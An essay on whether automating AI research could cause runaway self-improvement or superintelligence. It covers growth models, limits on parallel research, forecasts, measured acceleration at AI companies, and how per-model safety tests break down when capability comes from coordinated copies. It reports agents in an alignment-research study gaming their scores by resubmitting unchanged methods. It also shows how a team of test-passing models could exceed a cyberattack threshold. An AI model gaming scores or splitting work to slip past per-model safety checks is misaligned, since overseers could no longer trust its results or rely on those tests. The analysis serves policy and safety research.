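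The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple version of the chip loop in 1985. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over all the work of improving them. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speeds become infinite after four years, even though the researchers never get smarter. Ord points out that the example omits several things, including the growing amount of research each doubling takes and the time needed to manufacture a new kind of chip. Genewein and colleagues also note that AI can't speed up manufacturing without limit.

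In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine the loops in one model. Research in each sector can make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, even if feedback within software research would not be enough by itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors.

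Ord notes that people who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before output becomes infinite, so one can take this seriously without believing in infinite output. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is an important qualification for the capped case. Cheaper AI researchers can do more of the tasks they are already able to do, but if some tasks in chip design or manufacturing are beyond the cap on AI's abilities, people must keep doing them, and those tasks could limit the speed of overall progress.

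### Code, accumulated data and cooperation

So far, the loop has run through better designs for AI systems and their hardware. Genewein and colleagues describe this as one of three routes to recursive improvement, and compare each to a way human abilities grew. Better code and designs correspond to genetic evolution, and useful data that agents produce and reuse corresponds to culture. The third route is cooperation, through specialisation and the division of labour. People had to rely mainly on culture and cooperation because genes change slowly, but AI researchers can rewrite an AI system's design directly.

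A limit on single models blocks only part of the first route. AI researchers can't make the model more capable by improving its design, but they can make it cheaper to run until it reaches the efficiency floor. After that, they can still improve the chips.

The second route takes two forms. Developers can train the next model on what earlier ones produced, as they did with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go to a superhuman level from games it played against itself. A true ceiling on models would prevent such training from raising their ability any further. But even without retraining, agents can use what others have made. A tool, a proof or a note about a failed experiment saves work for every agent that finds it later. For example, the second formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem started with 47 lemmas proved in the first.

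This accumulation can compound without smarter models or more chips, because better tools help agents build still better ones. But agents have to find the right item among millions and understand it, so the benefit of adding to the library may shrink as it grows. The standard model would capture some of this as a rise in A, since an agent that reuses a proof gets the same result with less compute.

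Cooperation becomes recursive when a group uses the savings from specialisation to grow, which lets it support new specialists. Genewein and colleagues observe that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm for his food, even with all the earlier science available to him. An AI agent doesn't need food, and an instance told to act as a chemist uses as much compute as one told to act as an editor. A company could save compute by training a small model for each job, but most of the savings would come from cheaper models, which is the first route again. Better organisation can still improve results, as Cursor's experiment showed, but there is little evidence yet that each improvement in organisation makes the next one easier.

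All three routes need a way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement, because nobody knows how to make it improve as fast as the AI it has to judge. The problem is easier if the company only wants a cheaper model of the same ability, because it can give the old and new models the same tasks and compare their results and costs. But if every cheaper generation loses a little judgement that no test detects, the company could end up with a billion researchers with worse judgement than the million it started with.

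## How much research can be done at the same time

If running costs fell a thousandfold, the company's million AI researchers would become a billion. In the standard growth model, all of them can do useful research at once. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that there is a limit on how many can do so at any given time. This limit could delay or even prevent runaway progress when r is above 1.

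The argument starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. If a factory owner doubles the workers, machines and land, output at least doubles, because a second factory can repeat what the first one does. A second research team can also repeat the first team's work, but a second copy of the same algorithm is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore speed up progress only if somebody can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

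The standard model partly accounts for repeated work. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows Bloom and colleagues in setting λ at 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 68% faster. But the model applies the same discount to every doubling, however large the workforce already is. By this model, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 32,000 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take 17 minutes.

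Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, make them and test them, probably over several rounds. No number of engineers using today's tools could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

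Such tools are what Trammell calls *parallelisation technology*, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at the same time. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is another example. If N is the number of researchers and P is the number that the available tools can put to use, then

effective research input = whichever is smaller, N or P

A company with a million researchers and tools good enough for 100,000 gains nothing by adding researchers, but better tools could raise its research input tenfold.

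P can rise as tools improve, so this limits the speed of research, not how far it can eventually go. Ord similarly distinguishes a ceiling on how intelligent AI can become from a limit on how quickly it can improve. A company could face both if its models stayed at the level of a good researcher and its tools couldn't keep all of them busy.

Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has usually improved fast enough for researchers to be the scarcer input. But it has never had to keep up with an automated workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. Once AI does all the research, the AI workforce could grow that much in months or years, even if efficiency improves no faster than it does today. The paper also warns that economists have tested the standard model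 only against growth of a few percent a year.

### Three cases

Putting the smaller of N and P into the standard model gives a simple version of Trammell's argument:

growth rate of A = δ × min(N, P)^λ × A^(−β)

When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, N is proportional to A, the efficiency of the software. Suppose that P is proportional to A^φ. If φ is 1, the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows. If φ is 0.5, then when the workforce grows 100-fold, the tools can support only ten times as many researchers as before.

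When P is the smaller of the two, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φλ − β). It rises as A rises only if φ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. This gives Trammell's three cases:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the workforce grows (φ of 1 or more), the standard result holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier (here, φ between 1/r and 1), growth still explodes, but later.
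- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth (φ equal to 1/r), automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

If φ is below 1/r, growth slows down.

For a numerical example, we can use the values from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which averages estimates from three fields of AI research. They are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is 1.39 and 1/r is 0.72. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Suppose the company starts with a million researchers and can use exactly that many. After ten doublings, it has about a billion.

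| φ | What growth does | Time for ten doublings | Researchers it can then use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explodes | 18 months | 1 billion |
| 0.8 | Explodes more slowly | 33 months | 260 million |
| 0.72 | Stays exponential | 45 months | 150 million |
| 0.5 | Slows down | 12 years | 32 million |

The formula reaches infinity after 19 months in the first row and after about five years in the second. The value of r is the same in every row, so we can't tell from an estimate of r which row applies. If r were below 1, growth wouldn't explode in any of them. If r is above 1, we also need an estimate of φ to know whether growth would explode, though many people treat r above 1 as enough.

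The times are less certain than the boundary between the cases, because they depend on the individual values of λ and β, while the boundary depends only on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the rate of progress, which is hard to believe if they often repeat each other's work.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves a matching threshold for a company that moves a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. The same formula applies whether the unused researchers are doing other work or have nothing useful to do. With r = 1.39, growth slows to exponential if the unused share rises to 47% by the time A has grown tenfold and 85% by the time it has grown a thousandfold. A constant unused share only delays the explosion. If that share is 90%, the explosion takes 25 times as long with λ = 1.40, or four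 times as long with λ = 0.6.

The limit can also be modelled as diminishing returns instead of a strict ceiling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits Trammell with suggesting a formula in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to a billion would then only triple the growth rate. If AI did the research, growth would keep accelerating but would never become infinite in a finite time. The formula is strict about the benefit of adding researchers, but generous in leaving out the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

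### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Part of the ceiling comes from what Trammell calls *serial depth*, the chain of computations in which each must wait for the one before.

Trammell argues that a company couldn't avoid the wait by trying everything at once, however many chips it had, because there are too many possibilities. Even if each weight were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Just storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better when they know how earlier experiments turned out.

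Each training run also has serial depth, because every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips.

The longest of these experiments are the training runs for frontier models, which can take three months or more. A company that needs the result of one run before it can design the next can complete at most four a year, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes two ways to reduce the wait. Developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same level of ability with less training. It is unclear how much either can shorten the wait.

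A limit on individual models would shorten the wait for a company that only wants to make its current model cheaper. But testing a new kind of model at full size could still take months.

### Plans that have to fit together

The rest of the ceiling comes from coordination. According to Trammell, a million AI researchers are useful only to the extent that they can avoid duplicating each other's plans, spread out over the promising directions, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

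The AI workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A model uses between 50,000 and 5 million tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. If expert-level models need no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ.

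Because AI researchers can share knowledge and experiment logs easily, Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in P. But if the workforce keeps growing, it may eventually catch up with that increase.

How soon the workforce reaches the ceiling depends on φ. Suppose that after the jump the company can coordinate ten times as many researchers as it has. The workforce then reaches the ceiling after growing 100-fold if φ is 0.5, or 100,000-fold if φ is 0.8. If models can't get smarter and running costs can fall only a thousandfold, the workforce can grow at most 1,000-fold on the same chips, and a tenfold jump leaves room for all of that growth if φ is at least two-thirds. So the ceiling may matter less if models are capped than if software can keep improving for much longer.

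Better judgement would also get more from the same number of experiments, because a team that picks the right experiment first doesn't need to run the others. Trammell notes that AI systems may develop "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, much more quickly than people can. A limit on individual models would largely prevent this, and the company would depend more on the number of models it runs, at a time when additional models may be hard to use.

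Trammell also mentions an advantage that doesn't require smarter models. AI researchers presumably won't leave to start competing companies, and in some growth models this speeds up technological progress a great deal. But a company gains this advantage only once, as with the jump in coordination.

The agents could also improve the tools that coordinate them, and φ partly measures how well they do this. Organisation improved quickly in Cursor's swarms and in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but people designed much of it. Trammell points out that raising the ceiling is itself a research problem, with the same constraints as any other. Better coordination also doesn't shorten a training run.

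### An experiment with larger and larger teams

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling can rise, and proposes an experiment to find out. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, then measure each team's progress. This would show at what size additional agents mostly repeat work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much that size changes.

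The experiment has to distinguish diminishing returns to team size from diminishing returns as the easy improvements run out. If a team of ten worked for a week and a team of 100 then took over, the larger team might achieve less simply because the first team had already made the easy improvements. Every team would therefore have to start from the same point.

The suggested problem is the competition to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, training it to the required standard took 45 minutes on eight chips in early 2024. Contributors cut this to three minutes by January 2025 and to two minutes and 20 seconds later that year.

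The history of this contest could also provide evidence without a new experiment. In the paper behind the Epoch AI report, Trammell suggests checking whether each past improvement works without the others. If so, different people could have found them at the same time. If one improvement helps only once another is in place, researchers probably had to find them one after the other.

Nobody appears to have published the team-size experiment by early December 2026. The nearest test varied the number of chips. SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on many machines, gave one agent 16 graphics chips and a script for training a small model. The agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time. For instance, it found the best of six model widths in one round instead of six. It reached its final result in about eight hours. Reaching the same result with one experiment at a time would have taken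 about 72 hours, according to a simulation.

That is a ninefold speed-up from 16 times the chips. If Amdahl's law explained the whole gap between 9 and 16, about 5% of the work would have to happen in sequence, and no number of chips could finish the work in much less than four hours. This estimate is rough because some of the parallel experiments may have been unnecessary. The test also doesn't measure coordination between agents, because a single agent made all the plans.

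Agents have worked on NanoGPT itself, but not in teams of different sizes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the coding agents Codex and Claude Code tried for two weeks to reduce the number of training steps. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. Claude Code's best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. In another of Prime Intellect's tests, each agent worked alone on its own machine and could see only its own files.

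The agents began from a record that people had already worked hard to lower. Their 10,000 runs may therefore have yielded only a 2% improvement because the remaining improvements were hard to find, rather than because parallel work has strongly diminishing returns. Trammell's design is meant to avoid confusing these two explanations.

Even the full NanoGPT experiment would provide little evidence about the delays that long experiments cause in frontier research, though it would be a good test of how well agents coordinate. A thousand NanoGPT runs of two minutes and 20 seconds take 39 hours one after another, whereas a thousand three-month training runs would take 250 years.

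### Automated alignment researchers

In a study at Anthropic, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of agents problems closer to real AI research. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong).

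Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and send it to a separate evaluator. The agent then posted its code and score on a forum that the other four could read. The score was the fraction by which the method closed the gap between the original model and a perfect one, averaged over several tests.

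The best methods reduced all ten problems. Experienced human researchers had also submitted ideas for seven of them, and on those seven the agents beat the best human idea after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether more agents would have done better. They used 12 agents instead of five on two larger models, but those agents had a week and worked on all ten problems together, so the results aren't comparable.

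Chen and colleagues did test one piece of parallelisation technology, the forum where agents read each other's results, by removing it. The score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, as we would expect if shared results save agents from repeating work. But each figure comes from a single run, and in a similar test of the literature review that the agents normally start with, the complete system scored 29.4%. The complete system's two scores therefore differ by about as much as the forum seemed to contribute, and Chen and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

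The agents also tended to choose the same approach. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. A hundred more agents might well have done the same. Scores still kept rising as the agents refined their methods, and teams that explored more widely did no better. Starting the five agents from five different human ideas didn't help either.

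Requiring originality can make the methods more varied. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected methods that weren't new enough. The winning methods became more original, and their main scores were as good as before or better. But in a separate test of behaviour in conversation, the new method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

Some of the agents' repetition was deliberate. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. A larger team gets more chances at a lucky score even if none of its agents cheat, so the experiment with growing teams would have to retest each team's best result to distinguish progress from luck.

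Short experiments were an important part of the agents' success, because they let each agent try about 30 methods in two days. If each trial had taken a week, 30 rounds would have taken about seven months, and adding agents would not have shortened any round. Chen and colleagues expect this problem in research on failures that appear only when an agent works for days. They suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that researchers run only the most promising long experiments. Such a specialised predictor might supply some research taste even if general models had stopped improving, but it would need enough results from long experiments to learn from.

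## Runaway self-improvement and superintelligence as separate outcomes

Superintelligence is a level of capability, while runaway self-improvement is a rate at which capability grows, so a company can get either one without the other. For example, a company whose coordination tools can't keep up with its workforce may never get runaway improvement, but it could still build an organisation that outperforms any group of human experts.

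Suppose an organisation of AI agents triples its research output every year. Its growth rate is constant, so this is not runaway self-improvement. But if it starts with a tenth of the output of a large group of experts, it overtakes them in just over two years and reaches ten times their output in just over four.

In the earlier example with r = 1.2, AI researchers who only made their own model cheaper to run grew in number from a million to a billion in seven and a half months. This was a runaway, with growth accelerating until the cost could fall no further. But if a billion of these researchers can't solve anything that a thousand couldn't, the runaway has not given the company superintelligence.

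Which outcome occurs depends mostly on whether single models keep improving, and on whether organising many of them adds much to what one can do. The answers combine into four scenarios:

| | Organisation adds much | Organisation adds little |
|---|---|---|
| **Models keep improving** | Researchers get smarter and more numerous. A runaway is most likely here. Chips and experiments set the limit. | Progress comes with each new model and could still run away. Training runs and other serial experiments set the limit. |
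| **Models stall** | An organisation could become superintelligent over several years without a runaway. Coordination sets the limit. | Today's abilities become cheap and widespread. The speed at which people put them to use sets the limit. |

### Smarter models in better organisations

If models keep improving and also work well together, the two gains multiply. A better model makes every AI researcher better at choosing experiments, and better tools let more of them work at once.

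The best-known forecasts of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group now uses a quantitative model with a series of thresholds, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To estimate when it will arrive, the group estimates the factor by which AI already speeds up engineers and subtracts 1, because a factor of 1 means no speed-up. They assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. For example, a factor of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

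A later threshold, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, comes when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The model also allows AI researchers to improve in research taste, so its takeoff doesn't depend only on their number.

The group's forecast dates have moved a lot in 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, even the most bullish member of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the group's minds in November. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the assessment implied that AI's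 contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development.

If one heavily redacted report can move a forecast this far, the forecast depends a lot on how much AI speeds up research today, which is hard to measure. But people who stress the bottlenecks may still agree about the outcome. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce an explosion, and Ord's doubts about infinite growth don't rule out very fast growth.

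### Superintelligence by organisation alone

Models might instead stop improving at the level of a good researcher while organisations of them keep growing. Genewein and colleagues come closest to expecting superintelligence in this case. They suggest that the main question may be whether scaling can continue for long enough, rather than whether it would be sufficient.

We can turn their own standard, which is to beat some 30,000 experts at a ten-year problem in a tenth of the time, into a rough timetable. It rests on five assumptions:

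- The company can run a million instances at the start and four times as many each year, thanks to better chips and algorithms on a flat budget.
- It can usefully put 1,000 instances on one open research problem at first, as many as Anthropic used to repeat its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Better tools triple that number every year.
- Each instance works at human pace at first and becomes 1.5 times as fast each year.
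- A team's speed grows with its size to the power 0.6, the middle of Ord's range for swarms, and the same is true of the human experts.
- The problem takes only thinking and computing, and no step in it is beyond a good researcher.

After t years, the team's speed compared with that of the experts is

relative speed = 1.5^t × (1,000 × 3^t / 30,000)^0.6

The last column counts how many such teams the company could run at once, allowing for the extra computing power that faster instances need.

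| Year | Instances at human pace | Usable team | Pace of each instance | Time to solve the experts' ten-year problem | Teams at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1× | 77 years | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 million | 3,000 | 1.5× | 27 years | 890 |
| 2 | 16 million | 9,000 | 2.3× | 9 years | 790 |
| 3 | 64 million | 27,000 | 3.4× | 3.2 years | 700 |
| 4 | 256 million | 81,000 | 5.1× | 13 months | 620 |
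| 5 | 1 billion | 243,000 | 7.6× | 4.5 months | 550 |

In year 0 the company has far more workers than the expert group but would take almost eight times as long, because it can't get more than a thousand of them to work on the same thing. It catches up with the experts around the end of the second year and meets the standard shortly after the fourth. The team's speed grows 2.9-fold every year, so there is no runaway.

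No team ever uses more than about 0.2% of the company's computing power. If running costs suddenly began falling much faster, the company could start more projects, but none would finish sooner unless it could also coordinate larger teams or use the savings to work faster. On these assumptions, Genewein and colleagues are worrying about the wrong shortage, because the company has enough instances from the beginning but lacks ways to use them together.

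The date depends most on how fast the usable team grows:

| What changes | Years until the company meets the standard |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1 |
| Usable team grows tenfold a year | 2.4 |
| Usable team doubles each year | 5.3 |
| Instances never get faster | 6.6 |
| Usable team stays at 1,000 | 10.7 |
| Neither team size nor pace improves | Never |

Changing the exponent from 0.6 to any value between 0.5 and 0.7 still gives an answer of about four years, because a lower value counts against the large human group too. But using the same exponent for both groups overrates the AI team, because the agents are copies of one model, while the thirty thousand human experts have different training and make different mistakes.

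The last assumption matters more than the arithmetic. If a problem needs an idea that no instance could reach, even in small steps, then the table's date is wrong because the instances will never solve it.

An organisation also cannot speed up a slow experiment by thinking faster. If the experts spent three of their ten years waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, and nobody can shorten the wait, a team that thinks infinitely fast still needs three years, so it beats the experts but misses the tenfold speed-up. A smarter model might need fewer experiments, but this scenario doesn't include one. The organisation would therefore pass the experts in mathematics and software years before it passed them in medicine, and it might never pass them on "virtually all" tasks, as the definition requires.

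On this path, superintelligence would not arrive on a single day. Genewein and colleagues think that there may be "a series of transformative societal changes" across many fields, rather than the usual picture of one great change when human-level AI arrives. They are describing a future in which progress keeps accelerating, but the description fits steady growth at least as well.

### Slow, visible and dependent on chips?

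Some features of this scenario seem reassuring. The company has to build up its organisation over years, in large data centres, and no new model is suddenly far more capable than the last. The company's agents also coordinate by writing to each other, which leaves a record.

But the pace could be much less smooth than in the table. Once somebody has written better coordination software, every team can use it the same day. The usable team size might stay at 1,000 instances for three years and then jump to 100,000 in a week. The company would already have the chips, since it had been running all those instances on other work.

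That also makes the change hard to see from outside. A data centre uses about as much electricity when its instances do a million separate jobs as when they work on one. Outsiders already find it hard to follow progress inside the companies. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that one model was a step up and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its internal models are included. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their own AIs as the public does.

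Dependence on compute is the best of the three reasons for reassurance, at least in the early years. An organisation must pay for the compute all its members use on every task, so only a few companies could afford a feat when it first becomes possible. But the price of any particular feat would then fall quickly, without another large training run. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if compute costs fall fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

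### Smarter models that gain little from company

Individual models could also keep improving while groups of models add little except speed. A company would then get its best results from its newest model, and running a million copies would mainly get more separate jobs done. Any superintelligence would be what Bostrom calls "quality superintelligence".

Ord's estimates for swarms fit this scenario fairly well, because if a swarm mainly saves time, any new abilities have to come from better models. Like Ord, Naam has doubts about what large numbers of agents can do, but he is also sceptical of the benchmark trends, so he would probably expect slower gains from single models too.

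Progress would come in steps, one for each generation of models, and would be limited by how quickly a company can train a model, learn from it and train the next. Self-improvement could still run away, with organisations of agents contributing little. If each model had enough research taste to halve the number of experiments needed for its successor, generations would arrive faster and faster until the training runs themselves took up most of the time.

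### Cheap, widespread and no smarter

If models stop improving and organising them adds little, superintelligence does not arrive, but a great deal still changes because today's abilities keep getting cheaper. This is the simplest form of Cognitive Industrialization. Genewein and colleagues ask what would happen if almost anybody could, for a few dollars, repeat AI projects such as translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, or finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafting fixes for them.

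Tasks that still needed people would then hold back the rest of the economy. Competition would also use up some of the savings. For example, if AI makes attacking and defending computers cheaper, both sides may do far more of it.

Few people confidently predict this outcome. Holme raises something similar, but only as a possibility. Genewein and colleagues accept that the present kind of AI could reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade, but they don't expect organisations to be equally limited.

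### When institutions set the pace

One prominent position doesn't belong to any of the four scenarios, because it is about what happens after AI becomes capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. They think this slower pace will determine how fast society is transformed. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but took time to spread.

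Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI discovers drugs much faster, clinical trials will still take years. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and people who treat the trials as settling the question. They want to find out how to make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is about how quickly human-level AI would transform the world. According to *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), the people who worry least often expect human-level AI soon but think the transformation will take a long time. Cotra suggests measuring takeoff speed by how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries and spacecraft make in one calendar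 year. An organisation could be superintelligent at mathematics for some time while that number barely changed.

The argument from institutions is weaker for AI research itself, because an AI company can give its agents new responsibilities overnight, while a drug company can't change the rules for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that a runaway is close for a different reason. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, so it may give some warning if the gap starts to close.

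### How much faster research has become

The best public evidence on whether a runaway has begun comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until late October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

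Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

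METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, and researchers at Anthropic reported only "signs of life" of this to METR.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies roughly a tenfold increase in effective research labour. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each supplied half the growth before, and compute still grows at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments hasn't risen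 faster than before, effective research labour has to be nine times as large (3² = 9). Cotra's figure is slightly higher because it allows for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold increase.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. After correcting for the added compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

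METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because it doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. The answer also depends partly on what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But the distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for a forecast, because a company can't keep tripling its chips as easily as it can copy a model.

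OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers who run several coding agents at once, write code faster and do more experiments. It warns that overall progress will probably lag behind these measures, and says that people still set the research priorities. In *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company's agents were doing three days' work for every day worked by its human researchers.

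OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed without help 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, and that some used as much as $23,000.

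### One step or the start of a runaway

One year of faster progress can't show that progress is running away. If the pace doubles once and stays there, Anthropic makes two years' progress in every year from now on. If it doubles annually, the company makes two years' progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. Both cases look the same at the end of the first year. Cotra's warning that superintelligence could be less than a year away applies only if the acceleration compounds.

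The pace of AI progress has had a one-off increase before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures that seems to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024. A new method can raise the pace without making it keep rising, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Genewein and colleagues add that the forces that speed research up and those that slow it down are hardest to tell apart early on, when the difference between them is still small.

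### Smarter researchers or more of them

The data show more clearly that single models have not stalled. Anthropic's index measures what individual models can do, and it has been rising faster, so as of late 2026 we are in neither of the two scenarios in which models stall. We can't tell from the index why the research behind those models sped up. Anthropic's researchers may have had smarter agents, more agents or faster agents.

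Cotra argues that the tenfold gain is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than like giving each a team of ten, because ten people never do ten times the work of one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people. This is a good argument that a tenfold gain is very large. But it compares AI with extra human staff, and a researcher with a hundred agents has a kind of team that nobody could have hired.

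OpenAI's figures measure both quality and quantity. The rise from 23% to 46% suggests that each agent has become more capable, unless researchers now give agents easier tasks or the software around the model has improved. The three days of agor work per human day and the amount each researcher spends both measure volume. All of these figures rose in the same months, as people used the models more because they were better, so the totals don't show the separate effects of quality and quantity.

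A company could separate the effect of better models from the effect of running more agents with a fairly simple trial. It would randomly divide its research teams into four groups. The first would get last spring's model and last spring's budget for running agents, the second the new model with the old budget, the third the old model with the new, larger budget, and the fourth the new model with the new budget. If the third group made most of the gains, the number of agents and their organisation would explain the acceleration, and much of it could continue after models stopped improving. If that group gained almost nothing, the acceleration would probably end when single models stopped improving.

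## Safety tests, thresholds and pauses when capability comes from organisation

Companies and governments mostly apply safeguards to one model at a time. Companies test a model before releasing it, laws set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and a cautious company may delay training its next model. All three work best if a model's weights largely determine what people can do with it. If much of the capability comes from how many copies someone runs and how they work together, a dangerous organisation could consist entirely of models that passed their tests.

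### Testing a model and testing a team

Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer networks, and considers the model safe if it succeeds in less than 5% of attempts. An attack has ten stages, and a failure at any stage ends it. The model has a 70% chance of getting through each stage, and each try at a stage costs $10. A single agent then completes the attack 0.7^10 = 2.8% of the time, for at most $100 per attempt, so the model passes the test.

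A team can do better than a single agent because it is obvious whether a stage has worked. If n agents try each stage and the team moves on when any of them succeeds, the chance of completing the attack is (1 − 0.3^n)^10.

| Tries per stage | Chance of completing the attack | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | $100 |
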